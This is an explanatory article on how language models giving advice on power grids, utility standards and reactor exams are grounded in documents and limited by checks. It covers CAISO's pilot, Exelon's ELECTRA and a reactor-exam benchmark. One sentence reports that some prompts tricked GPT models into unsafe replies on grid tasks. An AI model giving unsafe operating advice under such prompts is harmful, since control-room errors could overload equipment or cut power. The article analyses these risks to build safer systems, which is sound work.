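# Grounding and constraining language model advice on critical infrastructure

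## How a language model is given facts about a plant or network, and how its answers are limited

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on very large amounts of writing. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Companies that run power grids, nuclear plants and water networks are now testing language models as advisers. An engineer types a question about the plant or network, and the model answers in ordinary language.

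California's grid operator, CAISO, is a typical case. It processes hundreds of planned and unplanned outages a day, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* (July 2025). For each request to take equipment out of service, staff look up past records and calculate how the outage would affect the grid. In the pilot, a tool from the software vendor OATI searches operating procedures and earlier outages for passages and cases relevant to a new request. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of the project, that the tool's suggestions will stay advisory and operators will keep the final decision.

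Bad advice in a control room could overload equipment or cut power to customers, so engineers ground the model by giving it outside evidence (documents, data or simulation results) and tying its answers to that evidence. They also constrain it by limiting what it may do, say or conclude.

### One question from a control room

Suppose a repair crew is ready and a dispatcher asks: can we take this transmission line out of service at 14:00?

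Part of the answer is a procedure in the transmission operations manual of PJM (2026), which coordinates the high-voltage grid in all or part of thirteen US states and the District of Columbia. The line's owner files a request in advance. PJM studies it and tells the owner, by 14:00 two days before the planned start, whether it has approved the outage. PJM approves a request filed on time if the outage would not jeopardize reliability, and a late one only if the outage would also not cause congestion on the grid. On the day, the owner has to ask PJM's dispatcher for final approval half an hour before switching, so at 13:30 in this case. If limit violations appear after that approval, PJM orders the line back into service.

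The answer also depends on how heavily loaded the grid is. When a line goes out, its power shifts onto the remaining lines, and each of those overheats if it carries too much. PJM uses four ratings for each line, one for continuous use and three for emergencies. For most lines, the ratings change with air temperature, in steps of 5°F, and between day and night. If the flow on a line passes its long-term emergency rating, operators normally have 15 minutes to bring it down, by cutting off customers if nothing else works. They have five minutes if the flow passes the highest rating.

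A second line could also fail while the first is out. PJM calls a possible failure like this a contingency, and it runs the grid so that losing any single element would leave everything else within limits. Engineers call the check for this an N-1 test. For example, three identical lines between two substations might each be able to carry 500 megavolt-amperes (MVA, the unit of line ratings) in an emergency, with 900 MVA flowing across the three together. With one line out, the other two carry 450 MVA each, and the control-room display shows nothing wrong. If one of those two then fails, the last line has to carry all 900 MVA, which is over its limit. On a quieter day, with 480 MVA in total, the last line could carry the full load. So the answer to the dispatcher's question is no on the busy day and yes on the quiet one, and finding it requires a calculation.

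US reliability rules make such calculations routine. Operators evaluate the next day's conditions in advance, using inputs that include planned outages, according to *Proposed Definitions (OPA and RTA)* (2016) from NERC, which writes the reliability standards for North America's grids. They repeat the evaluation on live data, in some cases at least every 30 minutes. *Real-time Assessments* (2021), a joint paper by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the reliability bodies (ERO Enterprise), lists inputs including load, generator output, line outages, line ratings and the condition of protective equipment. Software does the arithmetic, but *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), guidance from the regional reliability body ReliabilityFirst, treats the assessment itself as a human judgment about the software's results.

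### Where the facts come from

A language model brought into the control room has almost none of this information. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems, that a model's knowledge is fixed when training ends and that it is prone to invent facts, which researchers call hallucinations, on new or obscure matters. A model given only the dispatcher's question can still reply fluently with a plausible loading in MVA, because predicting likely text does not require a measurement.

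The usual way to give a model facts from written procedures is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and gives the model relevant passages together with the question. The simplest version searches only once. If it retrieves the wrong passages, or too few, the model cannot request more, which Mishra and colleagues name as a cause of further hallucinations. Newer systems let the model search again with a better query.

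Measurements come from operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. On a power grid, the central part of OT is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers readings from the field and sends commands to equipment. A data historian is a database that stores those readings with timestamps, so an engineer can look up the load on a line at 14:00 yesterday.

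A language model can get facts about a plant or network through a tool call, a structured request for other software to run a query or calculation. Majumder, Dong and colleagues proposed in *Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models in the Electric Energy Sector* (2024) that models fetch SCADA data and call grid simulators this way. Slavchev, Keller and colleagues describe a working prototype in *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, which they presented at a conference in Texas in February 2026. A planning module uses the user's question to select documents, data tables or a script. If it selects a script, that script runs a grid simulation in a sealed-off environment, and the language model puts the printed results into words. On a synthetic model of Hawaii's grid with 40 buses (the points where lines and equipment connect), the language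 model could read from the printed results that bus 33 had 27.60 megawatts of active power and that no voltage was outside its limits.

Predicting what would happen if another line failed requires a simulation of that particular grid in its current state. A digital twin is a computational model of one particular physical system, updated with data from that system. The UK government's guidance *Digital Twin (official)* (2025) sets a strict standard, requiring a twin to match its counterpart to a known tolerance and to have a validation envelope, a stated range of conditions within which the match holds. Engineers can copy the twin, make a change in the copy, such as opening a line, and see the effect. PJM's real-time reliability model serves much the same purpose. PJM's software uses data from the owners of lines and generators to recalculate the state of the grid continuously.

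### Four ways a grounded answer can be wrong

An answer that has evidence can still fail in four ways. The evidence may not support what the answer states, it may not be true now, it may be the wrong evidence for the question, or the conclusion may not follow from it. Any one of these failures can occur without the other three.

Groundedness, or faithfulness, is the degree to which the supplied evidence supports the answer. Suppose three lines carry a total of 480 MVA on a quiet day, and the simulation puts all 480 MVA on the last line after a second failure. If the model writes 420, its answer is poorly grounded. The same is true if the outage record has the status "submitted" and the model writes that PJM has approved the outage. Slavchev and colleagues report that their design effectively prevents invented numbers because scripts do all the calculations. This removes one source of error,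 but the model still has to copy figures from a printed table into a sentence, and they show only a few example questions for that step.

Groundedness doesn't guarantee correctness, meaning agreement with the actual state of the plant, network or rule, because the evidence itself may be false. Suppose one of the three lines tripped ten minutes ago, but a broken communication link has left its switch showing as closed. The model reports three lines in service, as the data show, and advises that the outage can go ahead, which would actually leave a single line with no backup. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists inaccurate information reaching operators as a possible incident, and an attacker may send it on purpose to hide unauthorized changes. Control rooms catch some bad readings through state estimation, which compares redundant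 measurements, but PJM still warns that its real-time model is only as accurate as its input data.

Evidence can be accurate and current but still not apply to the question. Suppose a line is rated at 500 MVA on a cool night and 450 MVA on a hot afternoon. If the search returns the night rating, the quiet-day outage passes at 480 MVA, even though it exceeds the rating that applies at 14:00. The Texas prototype could make a related mistake because its scripts run with fixed inputs. When asked about a different line or hour, it could return a valid result for the wrong case.

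The last failure is in the reasoning. On the busy day, with the limit at 500 again, the model calculates that the two remaining lines would carry 450 MVA each and concludes that the outage is safe. Every figure is faithful to its source, up to date and relevant, but the model has left out the N-1 test.

A stronger language model should copy figures more reliably and skip fewer steps. It may also detect that a rating is for night use, if the rating is labeled. But it cannot detect that a switch is open when every reading it receives shows the switch closed. To find that out, the operator needs another sensor or a phone call to the substation. It also helps if the system records when each value was obtained and which document, sensor or calculation it came from, so that a dispatcher can see that the switch's last reading is ten minutes old.

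### Limits on what the model may do and conclude

Constraints can apply at any point between asking the model a question and operating the switch. The table lists the main kinds, with an example of each for the 14:00 outage.

| What the constraint limits | Example for the line outage |
|---|---|
| Data access | The model reads a copy of the measurements and has no connection to the control network. |
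| Tools | A whitelist, the fixed list of tools open to the model, includes "read line flow" and "run contingency study" but nothing that opens a breaker. |
| Form of the answer | The model must fill in set fields: approval status, predicted flow, applicable rating, and the source and time of each. |
| Numbers | Software compares each figure in the answer with the simulation output and rejects the answer if one does not match. |
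| Conclusions | Without a completed contingency study the model must abstain, that is, decline to answer or ask for what is missing. |
| Authority to act | The model advises, and PJM's dispatcher gives or refuses final approval. |

Operators already follow rules about which conclusions to act on. When PJM's contingency analysis and a line owner's analysis disagree, PJM operates to the more conservative result until the two sides can explain the difference. A system designer could apply the same rule to a language model, but would have to decide how to enforce it.

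The simplest way to give a model facts or rules is to write them into the prompt. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation from the University of Stuttgart, distinguishes the prompt template, which holds the developer's instructions, from the input, which holds the current data. Software then joins the two into one text. An instruction never to recommend an outage without a contingency study will influence the model's output, but it cannot guarantee that the model complies. In experiments on OpenAI's GPT models in 2024, Majumder and colleagues found that subtle changes in wording produced different answers and different code, which might violate operating limits such as voltage limits, and that some prompts tricked the models into unsafe replies. Models have since become much better at following instructions,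 but a designer who relies on an instruction still depends on the model to comply.

An enforced check runs in software outside the model. Before any recommendation reaches the dispatcher, a short program looks for a completed contingency study for this line and this hour. If it finds none, it blocks the recommendation, however confident the model's wording is. Xia also describes parsing the model's output into fixed machine-readable formats, which makes such checks much easier to write.

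Network hardware can enforce a limit even more firmly. NIST suggests separating control networks from office networks with, among other measures, unidirectional gateways, which pass data in one direction only. If a gateway only lets measurements out of the control network, no prompt can make the model operate a switch through it. This setup can still fit the UK definition of a digital twin, which includes data flowing both ways, if a person carries the decision back. The UK guidance also requires the physical system to stay safe without its twin.

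A check that compares two numbers is easy to program, but one that determines whether a paragraph of a procedure applies to a particular line is not. Errors in a check's data also make it unreliable. If its table held the night rating, the check would pass 480 MVA on a hot afternoon every time.

### Why many operators run smaller models on their own machines

Much of the relevant information is confidential. US law protects crucial grid data as Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information, which is closed to the public, and Majumder and colleagues point out that developers cannot train their models on it either. PJM keeps its detailed operating procedures in a separate manual that readers must apply to see. An operator that pasted such material into an online chatbot would send it to another company's servers.

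Slavchev and colleagues respond by keeping the model, documents and scripts on local hardware with no outside connection. They also argue that isolation reduces the danger of someone misusing the model's tools or running hostile code remotely. A local system also does not depend on an internet link, which is useful in a storm. CAISO has taken a middle course. The models for its pilot run in the vendor's data centers, which already held CAISO's data.

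An operator that hosts a model locally needs one that its developer allows people to download and that fits the available hardware. The Texas group used two of Meta's Llama models from 2024. The smaller has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), few enough to train further on a single workstation graphics card. The group ran the larger, with 70 billion, on two Nvidia H100 processors. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than either, but they are online services that operators cannot download. A small local model's rate of invented figures or faulty inferences is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the strongest models, although a false switch reading would mislead those models too.

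Slavchev and colleagues' further-trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.7735 on BERTScore, which rates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference text. The model answered without retrieval, and the test questions came from the same textbook material as the training questions. The score therefore reflects how well a small model learned to explain power engineering as a textbook would. It does not show whether such a model would give a dispatcher the right answer about a line at 14:00, and the group lists evaluation on real planning studies as future work.

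## Exelon's ELECTRA: answering from a utility's written standards

Exelon owns the electric utilities that serve Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore, Washington and nearby areas. Its engineers design the lines, transformers and meter cabinets that carry power from substations to customers, following written standards for clearances, ratings and safety margins. Some of these standards come from the National Electrical Safety Code, which covers power and communication lines across the United States, and each utility adds its own. *ELECTRA*, by Warren, Mandati and colleagues, reports that a typical operating company has over 7,500 pages of standards in 15 or more core documents. An engineer usually needs 10 to 30 minutes to look up one requirement by hand, and can still miss something. The problem has grown worse as experienced staff have left, because newer staff don't know where to look.

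Warren and colleagues in Exelon's analytics group built ELECTRA, a RAG system, to shorten the search through written standards. Four Exelon companies use it. Unlike the dispatcher's question about the 14:00 outage, a question about a standard usually needs no live measurements or contingency study, because the answer is already written down. ELECTRA has to find the right page and report its contents accurately.

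The design comes from Gastor, an earlier assistant for gas standards at Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), one of the four companies. Gastor is probably the tool that BGE staff call Gas GPT, since Warren led that project too. Barstow reports in *Innovation at the Ready* that before the tool existed, a keyword search of BGE's 1,700 pages of gas construction standards might return more than 1,000 hits. In March 2025, Exelon presented Gas GPT at the DISTRIBUTECH conference in a session titled *Generative AI is transforming Exelon's organization*. It also presented an assistant for electrical standards that used OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o models to answer questions about drawings.

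### From PDF pages to a searchable index

One question in the ELECTRA paper is what feature the hinged entry point of a current transformer cabinet must have. A current transformer scales a large current down so that a meter can measure it. According to page 104 of the Service and Meter Requirements Book, the door needs a sealing hasp (a metal fastening that takes a seal or lock) with a 7/16-inch hole.

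Software first has to turn the PDFs into searchable text. Simple PDF readers extract the words but lose the layout. A table that lists three cable sizes against three current limits can come out as six numbers in a row, and a language model may then pair a cable with the wrong limit. ELECTRA uses Docling, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research with two specialized AI models. One, trained on 81,000 hand-labeled pages, identifies headers, text blocks and figures and works out the reading order. The other reconstructs the rows and columns of tables, including tables with merged cells or no visible borders.

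The software then divides the text into chunks, which it stores and retrieves as units. It records each chunk's provenance: the document's name, the page number and the position in the section hierarchy. The system needs this record to direct an engineer to page 104 later.

Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so software can convert a question the same way and find the chunks with the closest lists. Figures go into a second index, each with its caption and a description, so a request to show a cabinet's configuration can bring up a drawing. A routing step checks whether a question needs the figures and skips the figure search when it doesn't, which saves time.

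### Two searches and one ranking

ELECTRA uses a hybrid search, inherited from Gastor, that combines keywords and embeddings. The question about the cabinet uses the words "entry point" where the standard has "door". A search by embeddings can match the two because they mean nearly the same thing here, but a keyword search cannot. Keyword search works better for part numbers, because one digit matters and the embeddings of two part numbers may be almost identical.

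The system ranks keyword matches with BM25, a formula that scores how well a passage matches the words of a query. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, so in a library of electrical standards "hinged" would add more than "transformer". Repeating a word raises the score by less each time. With a typical setting, in a passage of average length, one occurrence gives about 45% of the maximum score for that word, two give 63% and ten give 89%. BM25 also lowers the scores of long passages, which tend to contain more of every word. It then adds up the scores for all the query words, regardless of their order.

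The two searches produce two ranked lists, and their scores have no common scale. A passage might have a BM25 score of 14 and an embedding similarity of 0.82. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only a passage's position in each list. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, give each passage the score

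score = Σ 1 / (k + rank)

where the sum runs over the lists and k is a constant, which they set at 60. Suppose the passage about the hasp comes third in both lists. Its score is 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317. Another passage comes first in the keyword list, because it repeats "transformer cabinet" many times, but only eighth in the embedding list. Its score is 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311, so the hasp passage wins. With k = 0 the result would reverse, at 0.67 against 1.13, because first place would be worth three times as much as third. A larger k gives more weight to agreement between the lists.

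The exact value of k matters little. On a standard document collection, Cormack and colleagues' measure of ranking accuracy stayed between 0.212 and 0.215 for every k they tried from 10 to 100.

ELECTRA merges the text results with any figures it finds, then adds up to four pages on either side of each retrieved chunk. A hit on page 104 can bring in pages 100 to 108. This helps when a table runs over a page break or an exception to a rule appears on the next page. It also gives the model up to eight more pages of similar requirements, which it could confuse with the right one.

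Ranking doesn't help much when a question is vague. Early users typed phrases such as "transformer requirements" and got passages that were technically correct but came from a document they hadn't expected. Some also believed the system would learn from their use. Exelon now encourages specific questions and shows users which documents are in the index.

### Quoted answers with page numbers

The older version paraphrased the standards. It answered that the cabinet's entry point "must have a sealing hasp with a 7/16" hole" and attributed this to "the installation requirements". The answer is correct, but an engineer checking it would have to search the standards again. Users often asked for clearer sources.

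In the new version, the prompt requires a fixed format with the document's name, an exact quotation, a source tag and a page number. For the same question, the model now names the Service and Meter Requirements Book, page 104, and quotes the line "TRANSFORMER CABINET SHALL ALSO HAVE A HINGED DOOR WITH SEALING HASP (7/16" HOLE)". Warren and colleagues estimate that checking an answer now takes under a minute, but this is not based on a timed comparison. BGE had also struggled to put a value on Gas GPT, and took months to settle on a rough figure for the time saved per question, according to its award entry in the Southern Gas Association's *2025 SGA Awards Finalists* (2025).

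Quoting a standard preserves its exact specifications, although the paraphrase in this example also kept the 7/16 inches. Quoting also preserves the word "shall", which marks a requirement in a standard and which a model could soften to "should" when paraphrasing.

The format is only an instruction to the model, which can still alter a quoted word or attach the wrong page number. A short program could reject any answer whose quoted words do not appear in the retrieved chunk, but the paper describes no such check. The program would also miss errors in the text that Docling extracted. If Docling had misread the fraction, the quotation would match the extracted text and still be wrong, and an engineer would find the error only by opening the original page.

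A quotation can also be exact but incomplete. The word "also" in the hasp line suggests that nearby text in the book sets other requirements for the cabinet, and someone who read only the answer would miss them.

Quoting makes answers longer and choppier. If the answer depends on three sections, the engineer gets three quotations and has to combine them. Exelon's users accept this when they check compliance, but like it less when they want to understand a concept. By contrast, *Enhancing Security and Applicability of Local LLM-Based Document Retrieval Systems* (2025) describes an offline system for smart-grid documents whose prompt encourages answers of no more than 100 characters. The quoted hasp line takes up 80, which would leave 20 for the book's title and the page.

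### The test on 932 questions

Warren and colleagues compared the two versions on 932 questions about the standards of ComEd, Exelon's Chicago utility. Experts had verified an answer to each question and noted its source page. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated both versions' answers from 1 to 5 on three measures. Both versions retrieve documents, so the test does not measure how much retrieval improves a model's answers.

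| Measure | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 3.458 | 4.734 | +36.9% |
| Similarity to the expert answer | 2.796 | 3.107 | +11.1% |
| Coherence | 4.652 | 4.312 | −7.3% |

Groundedness rose on 86.9% of the questions and similarity on 33.2%. The paper's coherence figures are inconsistent. In the text, coherence scores stayed the same for 50.8% of answers and fell for 39.2%, but the results table lists "10.1% degraded" in the column for the share of questions that improved. The figures in the text leave about 10% of answers unaccounted for, so the 10.1% is probably the share that became more coherent, mislabeled as degraded.

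The gain in groundedness is by far the largest of the three changes and the hardest to interpret. The judge rated how well cited sources supported the claims, "with emphasis on direct quotes and document references", and the new prompt instructs the model to produce both. An answer could therefore score higher for its format even if its content stayed the same. This happened with the hasp, where a paraphrase scored 3 out of 5 and a quotation stating the same requirement scored 5.

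Exelon based its method on a Microsoft evaluation tool that has no such emphasis. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, the judge receives two facts about Marie Curie, the question of whether she was born in Paris, and the answer that she was born in Warsaw. The answer scores 5 out of 5 for groundedness, although it contains no quotation or citation. By that standard, the paraphrase about the hasp should also have scored close to 5 if the retrieved text contained the line on page 104.

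Readers cannot tell from the published averages how much of the improvement comes from format. Format added 2 points on the hasp question, and the average gain over all 932 questions was 1.276, so format could in principle account for all of it. Better table extraction and the extra pages may also have helped, but Exelon changed them at the same time as the prompt. Running the new prompt on the old index, and the old prompt on the new index, would separate the effects. Using a judge that scored only whether the retrieved text supports each claim would also separate them.

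AI judges may also favor answers with citations even when the citations are fabricated, according to earlier research reviewed in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). They can also score correct answers too low. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a judge that gave the minimum score of 1 to a correct answer that quoted its source, apparently because an extra framing sentence misled it. A human reviewer gave the same answer 4. Warren and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4o's scores. A newer judge would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still reward quotation marks if it followed the same instructions.

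The score for similarity to the expert answer is more informative for an engineer, because it comes closest to measuring correctness. It rose by 0.311 points, about a quarter of the gain in groundedness, and ended just above the middle of the scale. On two thirds of the questions it did not rise. An answer can score low because it is wrong, or because it is a correct quotation worded differently from the expert's summary. The paper doesn't report how many of the 932 answers were right.

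It doesn't measure completeness separately either. Microsoft treats groundedness and completeness as different qualities, since an answer can be fully supported and still leave out critical information. If a clearance rule has three conditions and the model quotes only one of them exactly, the answer is fully grounded, but an engineer who relies on it could install the equipment in the wrong place.

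### A quality score that penalizes "cannot find"

Engineers who use ELECTRA also see a score for each answer as an indication of its reliability. The RAG Answer Quality Score (RAQS) is a weighted sum:

RAQS = 0.5 CQS + 0.3 CU + 0.2 AC

The context quality score (CQS) depends on how highly the retrieved passages ranked, how close together they are and how varied their sources are. Citation usage (CU) is the share of available sources that the answer cites. Answer confidence (AC) falls when the answer contains phrases such as "cannot find" or "no information available". Exelon adjusted the weights by judgment during a pilot.

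The quoted answer about the hasp had a perfect groundedness score but a RAQS of only 0.59. The paper does not break this figure down, but the formula suggests a reason. The answer cites one source, tagged "doc9", so the model probably had at least nine to choose from. Suppose it had ten and each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. Then CU is 0.1, and if AC is 1 and CQS is 0.72, the total is 0.36 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.59. Citing all ten sources would raise the total to 0.86, even though one page is enough to answer the question.

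The effect is worse when the standards do not contain the answer. Suppose an engineer asks about a cabinet that the standards don't cover, and the search returns ten passages about similar cabinets, again with a CQS of 0.72. The system should say that it cannot find the requirement. That answer cites nothing, so CU is 0, and its wording might lower AC to 0.2. The score is 0.36 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.40. If the model instead applies the rule for another cabinet, cites three of the ten passages and expresses no doubt, the score is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.65. The wrong answer scores 0.25 higher than the right one, and the quality of the search doesn't affect this difference because both answers follow the same search.

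This matters more because Exelon also uses the score to guide how the system generates answers, which could make the system less likely to abstain when it cannot find an answer. Exelon could leave "cannot find" answers out of the score and show the engineer which documents the system searched. None of the score's three parts measures whether a quotation is accurate, whether the rule applies to the equipment in question or whether the document is still in force.

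### When a standard changes

An index is a copy of the documents as they were when the software processed them. If Exelon changed the hole in the hasp from 7/16 to 1/2 inch and published a new edition of the book, ELECTRA would keep retrieving the old page until someone processed the new file. The model would quote that page exactly and give the page number, and a judge that compares the answer with the retrieved text would score it 5 out of 5. The answer would be fully grounded but wrong, and a better language model would give the same answer from the same page.

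Adding the new edition is not enough if the old one stays in the index, because search by meaning hardly distinguishes them. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when an amendment changes a policy from 30 days to 60, the question is almost equally similar to both versions. Keyword search has the same difficulty, since an engineer who asks for the size of the hole doesn't type the number. Both editions could therefore come near the top of both lists, and rank fusion would keep them there.

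Software documentation has the same problem. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a developer asks how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. Ordinary retrieval also returns passages from versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, and the latter lists the function as deprecated, meaning developers should stop using it. VersionRAG records how versions of a document relate and uses those relationships in its search. It answered 90% of the questions in its test correctly, against 58% for ordinary retrieval, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A simpler protection, which *ContextNest* (2026) also uses, is to keep old editions out of the searchable index.

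Keeping ELECTRA's index current is partly an organizational problem, because each of the four Exelon companies revises its standards on its own schedule. Warren and colleagues list three measures. ELECTRA stores version information with the documents, so software can filter out old editions if someone has entered the information correctly. The owners of the standards notify the ELECTRA team of changes, which works if they remember. The team also rebuilds the index periodically, so an overlooked change leaves it out of date only until the next rebuild. The paper gives neither the rebuild interval nor a count of outdated answers.

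A company might add a second language model to check whether each cited document is still in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, 2026) tested this with internet standards, whose publisher records which document replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the old document. Four models judged the answers, given the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. With a correct record of replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup in the record would do the same.

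Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 cases from the texts alone, but only 1 when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that were still valid. A gap in a utility's list of current standards can therefore disable the check meant to catch outdated answers. ELECTRA's situation could be even harder, because the models in this experiment were given the newer document, while a judge cannot compare two editions if nobody has added the new one to the index.

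Barstow reports that when BGE's experts tested Gas GPT, they sometimes marked an answer as wrong, then found that the tool's answer followed the current rule and their own knowledge was out of date. Other apparent mistakes occurred because two standards contradicted each other, according to BGE's entry for the Southern Gas Association award. A mismatch between the tool and an expert is therefore a reason to check the documents before correcting either.

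Robert Rex, a senior gas engineering manager at BGE, told Barstow that staff should not base safety-related decisions on Gas GPT and still need to check its answers. Warren and colleagues write that users rely on the information for safety-critical decisions despite the system's disclaimers. The page number makes checking quick, but the engineer has to open the current edition of the standard, because page 104 of the copy ELECTRA indexed would still show a 7/16-inch hole.

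## The reactor operator examination: how much retrieval adds

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) measured how much retrieval improves a language model's answers in nuclear engineering, which Exelon's test of ELECTRA did not. The model answered 14 exam papers from a test that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to set for future reactor operators, first without any documents and then with passages from handbooks that the NRC recommends for study. The study also compared retrieval with training the model on practice questions.

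### The papers, the model and the handbooks

The Generic Fundamentals Examination covered knowledge that applies to any plant: how components such as pumps and valves work, how a chain reaction behaves, and how heat and water move. Each exam had 50 four-option questions, and candidates needed at least 80% to pass, with no rounding up. There were separate exams for pressurized water reactors, which keep the water in the core from boiling, and boiling water reactors, which send steam from the core to the turbine. The NRC ended the program in March 2022. Hwang and colleagues used every March exam from 2015 to 2021, seven for each reactor type. They left out three questions marked as deleted in the NRC's public copies, leaving 697.

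Hwang and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download and that takes images as well as text. They ran it on one workstation with no network connection because they wanted a model that a utility could host itself.

Software searched seven volumes of US Department of Energy handbooks with BM25, the keyword formula that ELECTRA also uses, and put the four best-matching chunks before the question. The team divided the handbooks in two ways. Fixed-size chunking cuts the text into pieces of 1,000 characters, even in the middle of an explanation, and repeats the last 200 characters of each piece at the start of the next. Structure-aware chunking uses font sizes and the table of contents to find headings and keeps each section together, in chunks that average about 1,435 characters.

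### Training on practice questions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on examples of good answers. The NRC publishes banks with 4,289 practice questions, and it took 40 of the 50 questions on each paper straight from them. Hwang and colleagues therefore deleted every practice question whose text matched a test question, and ended up with 3,577. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, received each of these with its correct answer and some handbook passages, and wrote a step-by-step explanation. Gemma then trained to reproduce the explanations. For a question X and an explanation made up of the tokens (words or parts of words) y₁ to y_T, the training reduces

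loss = − Σ log P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the explanation. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with 90% adds 0.11.

Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT) uses the same questions and explanations but puts four retrieved chunks before each training question, so P also depends on those chunks. This is meant to teach the model to use good passages and ignore useless ones.

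The table shows the share of the 697 questions that each configuration answered correctly and, in brackets, how many of the 14 papers it passed.

| Model | No retrieval | Fixed-size chunks | Structure-aware chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.94% (0) | 62.27% (0) | 64.56% (0) |
| After SFT | 75.61% (4) | 79.77% (8) | 77.62% (5) |
| After RAFT | not tested | 77.47% (5) | 75.47% (4) |

Retrieval alone added 10 to 13 points and fine-tuning alone added 24. Some of the 24 points may come from answering step by step rather than from new knowledge about reactors, because all the training examples contain step-by-step reasoning before the chosen option. None of the configurations separates the two effects.

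Near the pass mark, a small change in score can greatly change the number of passes. A candidate with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, and one with a 75% chance would pass about 26% of the time. Retrieval raised the fine-tuned model's score by only 4.2 points, but this doubled its passes from four to eight. Hwang and colleagues point out that nobody would call a person who passed 8 of 14 sittings reliably qualified.

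Some test questions still resembled practice questions, because the NRC writes five questions per exam by modifying ones from the bank. When the team removed 93 test questions that looked similar to training questions, the best score rose only from 79.77% to 79.80%.

### Why the gains do not add up

The base model answered 362 questions correctly. Fixed-size retrieval added 72 correct answers and fine-tuning added 165. The fine-tuned model with fixed-size retrieval answered 556 correctly, 43 fewer than the 599 it would have reached if the two gains had added up.

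Part of the reason is that retrieval and training can both correct the same wrong answer, and that correction counts only once. Gemini wrote its explanations from the same handbooks that the search covers, so Gemma had already learned some of what the passages would have supplied.

Fine-tuning also left fewer mistakes to correct, as the base model got 335 questions wrong and the fine-tuned model 170. Retrieval with fixed-size chunks reduced errors by 21% before fine-tuning and by 17% after it, so by this measure it remained almost as useful. With structure-aware chunks, the reduction fell from 26% to 8%, which suggests that whole handbook sections mostly repeated what the model had learned from fine-tuning.

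This would also explain why the better chunking method changed. Structure-aware chunks gave the base model its best score, but fixed-size chunks did better after both kinds of training. For a question about when water starts to boil inside a pump, a complete handbook section explains the pressures from the beginning, which helps a model that doesn't know the subject. A trained model may need only one formula. Fixed-size chunks overlap, so the same formula can appear in more than one, and Hwang and colleagues suggest this makes the search more likely to find it.

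They did not test this explanation, and the differences are small, at 16 questions before training, 15 after SFT and 14 after RAFT. They trained each model only once, and chance variation between training runs could account for differences this small. The two methods also supply different amounts of text, about 4,000 characters in four fixed-size chunks and about 5,700 in four average sections, which might matter as much as where the text is cut. A utility would do best to test both methods on the model it plans to use, and again if it retrains that model.

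### Questions with figures

Of the 697 questions, 136 come with a figure, such as a piping diagram. Fixed-size retrieval lowered the base model's score on these questions from 71.3% to 62.5%, but raised its score on the text-only questions from 47.2% to 62.2%.

The model always received the figure in the question, but retrieval added only text from the handbooks, not their diagrams. BM25 also searched using only the words of the question. If a question asks which valves in a diagram will open, the search may return four passages that mention valves but are unrelated to that diagram. These passages probably led the model to answer from general text when it should have relied on the figure, though the study did not test this. Structure-aware retrieval left the score on figure questions unchanged, so complete sections may be less misleading than fragments. The loss of 8.8 points amounts to 12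 questions, too few to estimate its size precisely.

Fine-tuning did not help with figures either. It changed the part of Gemma that processes language but not the part that processes images. The best configuration overall answered 93 of the 136 figure questions correctly, four fewer than the base model without retrieval.

EPRI Journal, the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute, warns utilities that an average gain from retrieval can hide failures caused by irrelevant or misleading sources. With retrieval, Gemma gained 10.3 points on average but did worse on one question in five. ELECTRA reduces this problem by indexing figures separately, and Hwang and colleagues plan to pass the handbooks' figures to the model as well.

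### How stronger models do on similar tests

Standard tests of retrieval in nuclear work are only starting to appear. In September 2025, the software company Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory announced what they called the first comprehensive set (American Nuclear Society, *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*, 2025).

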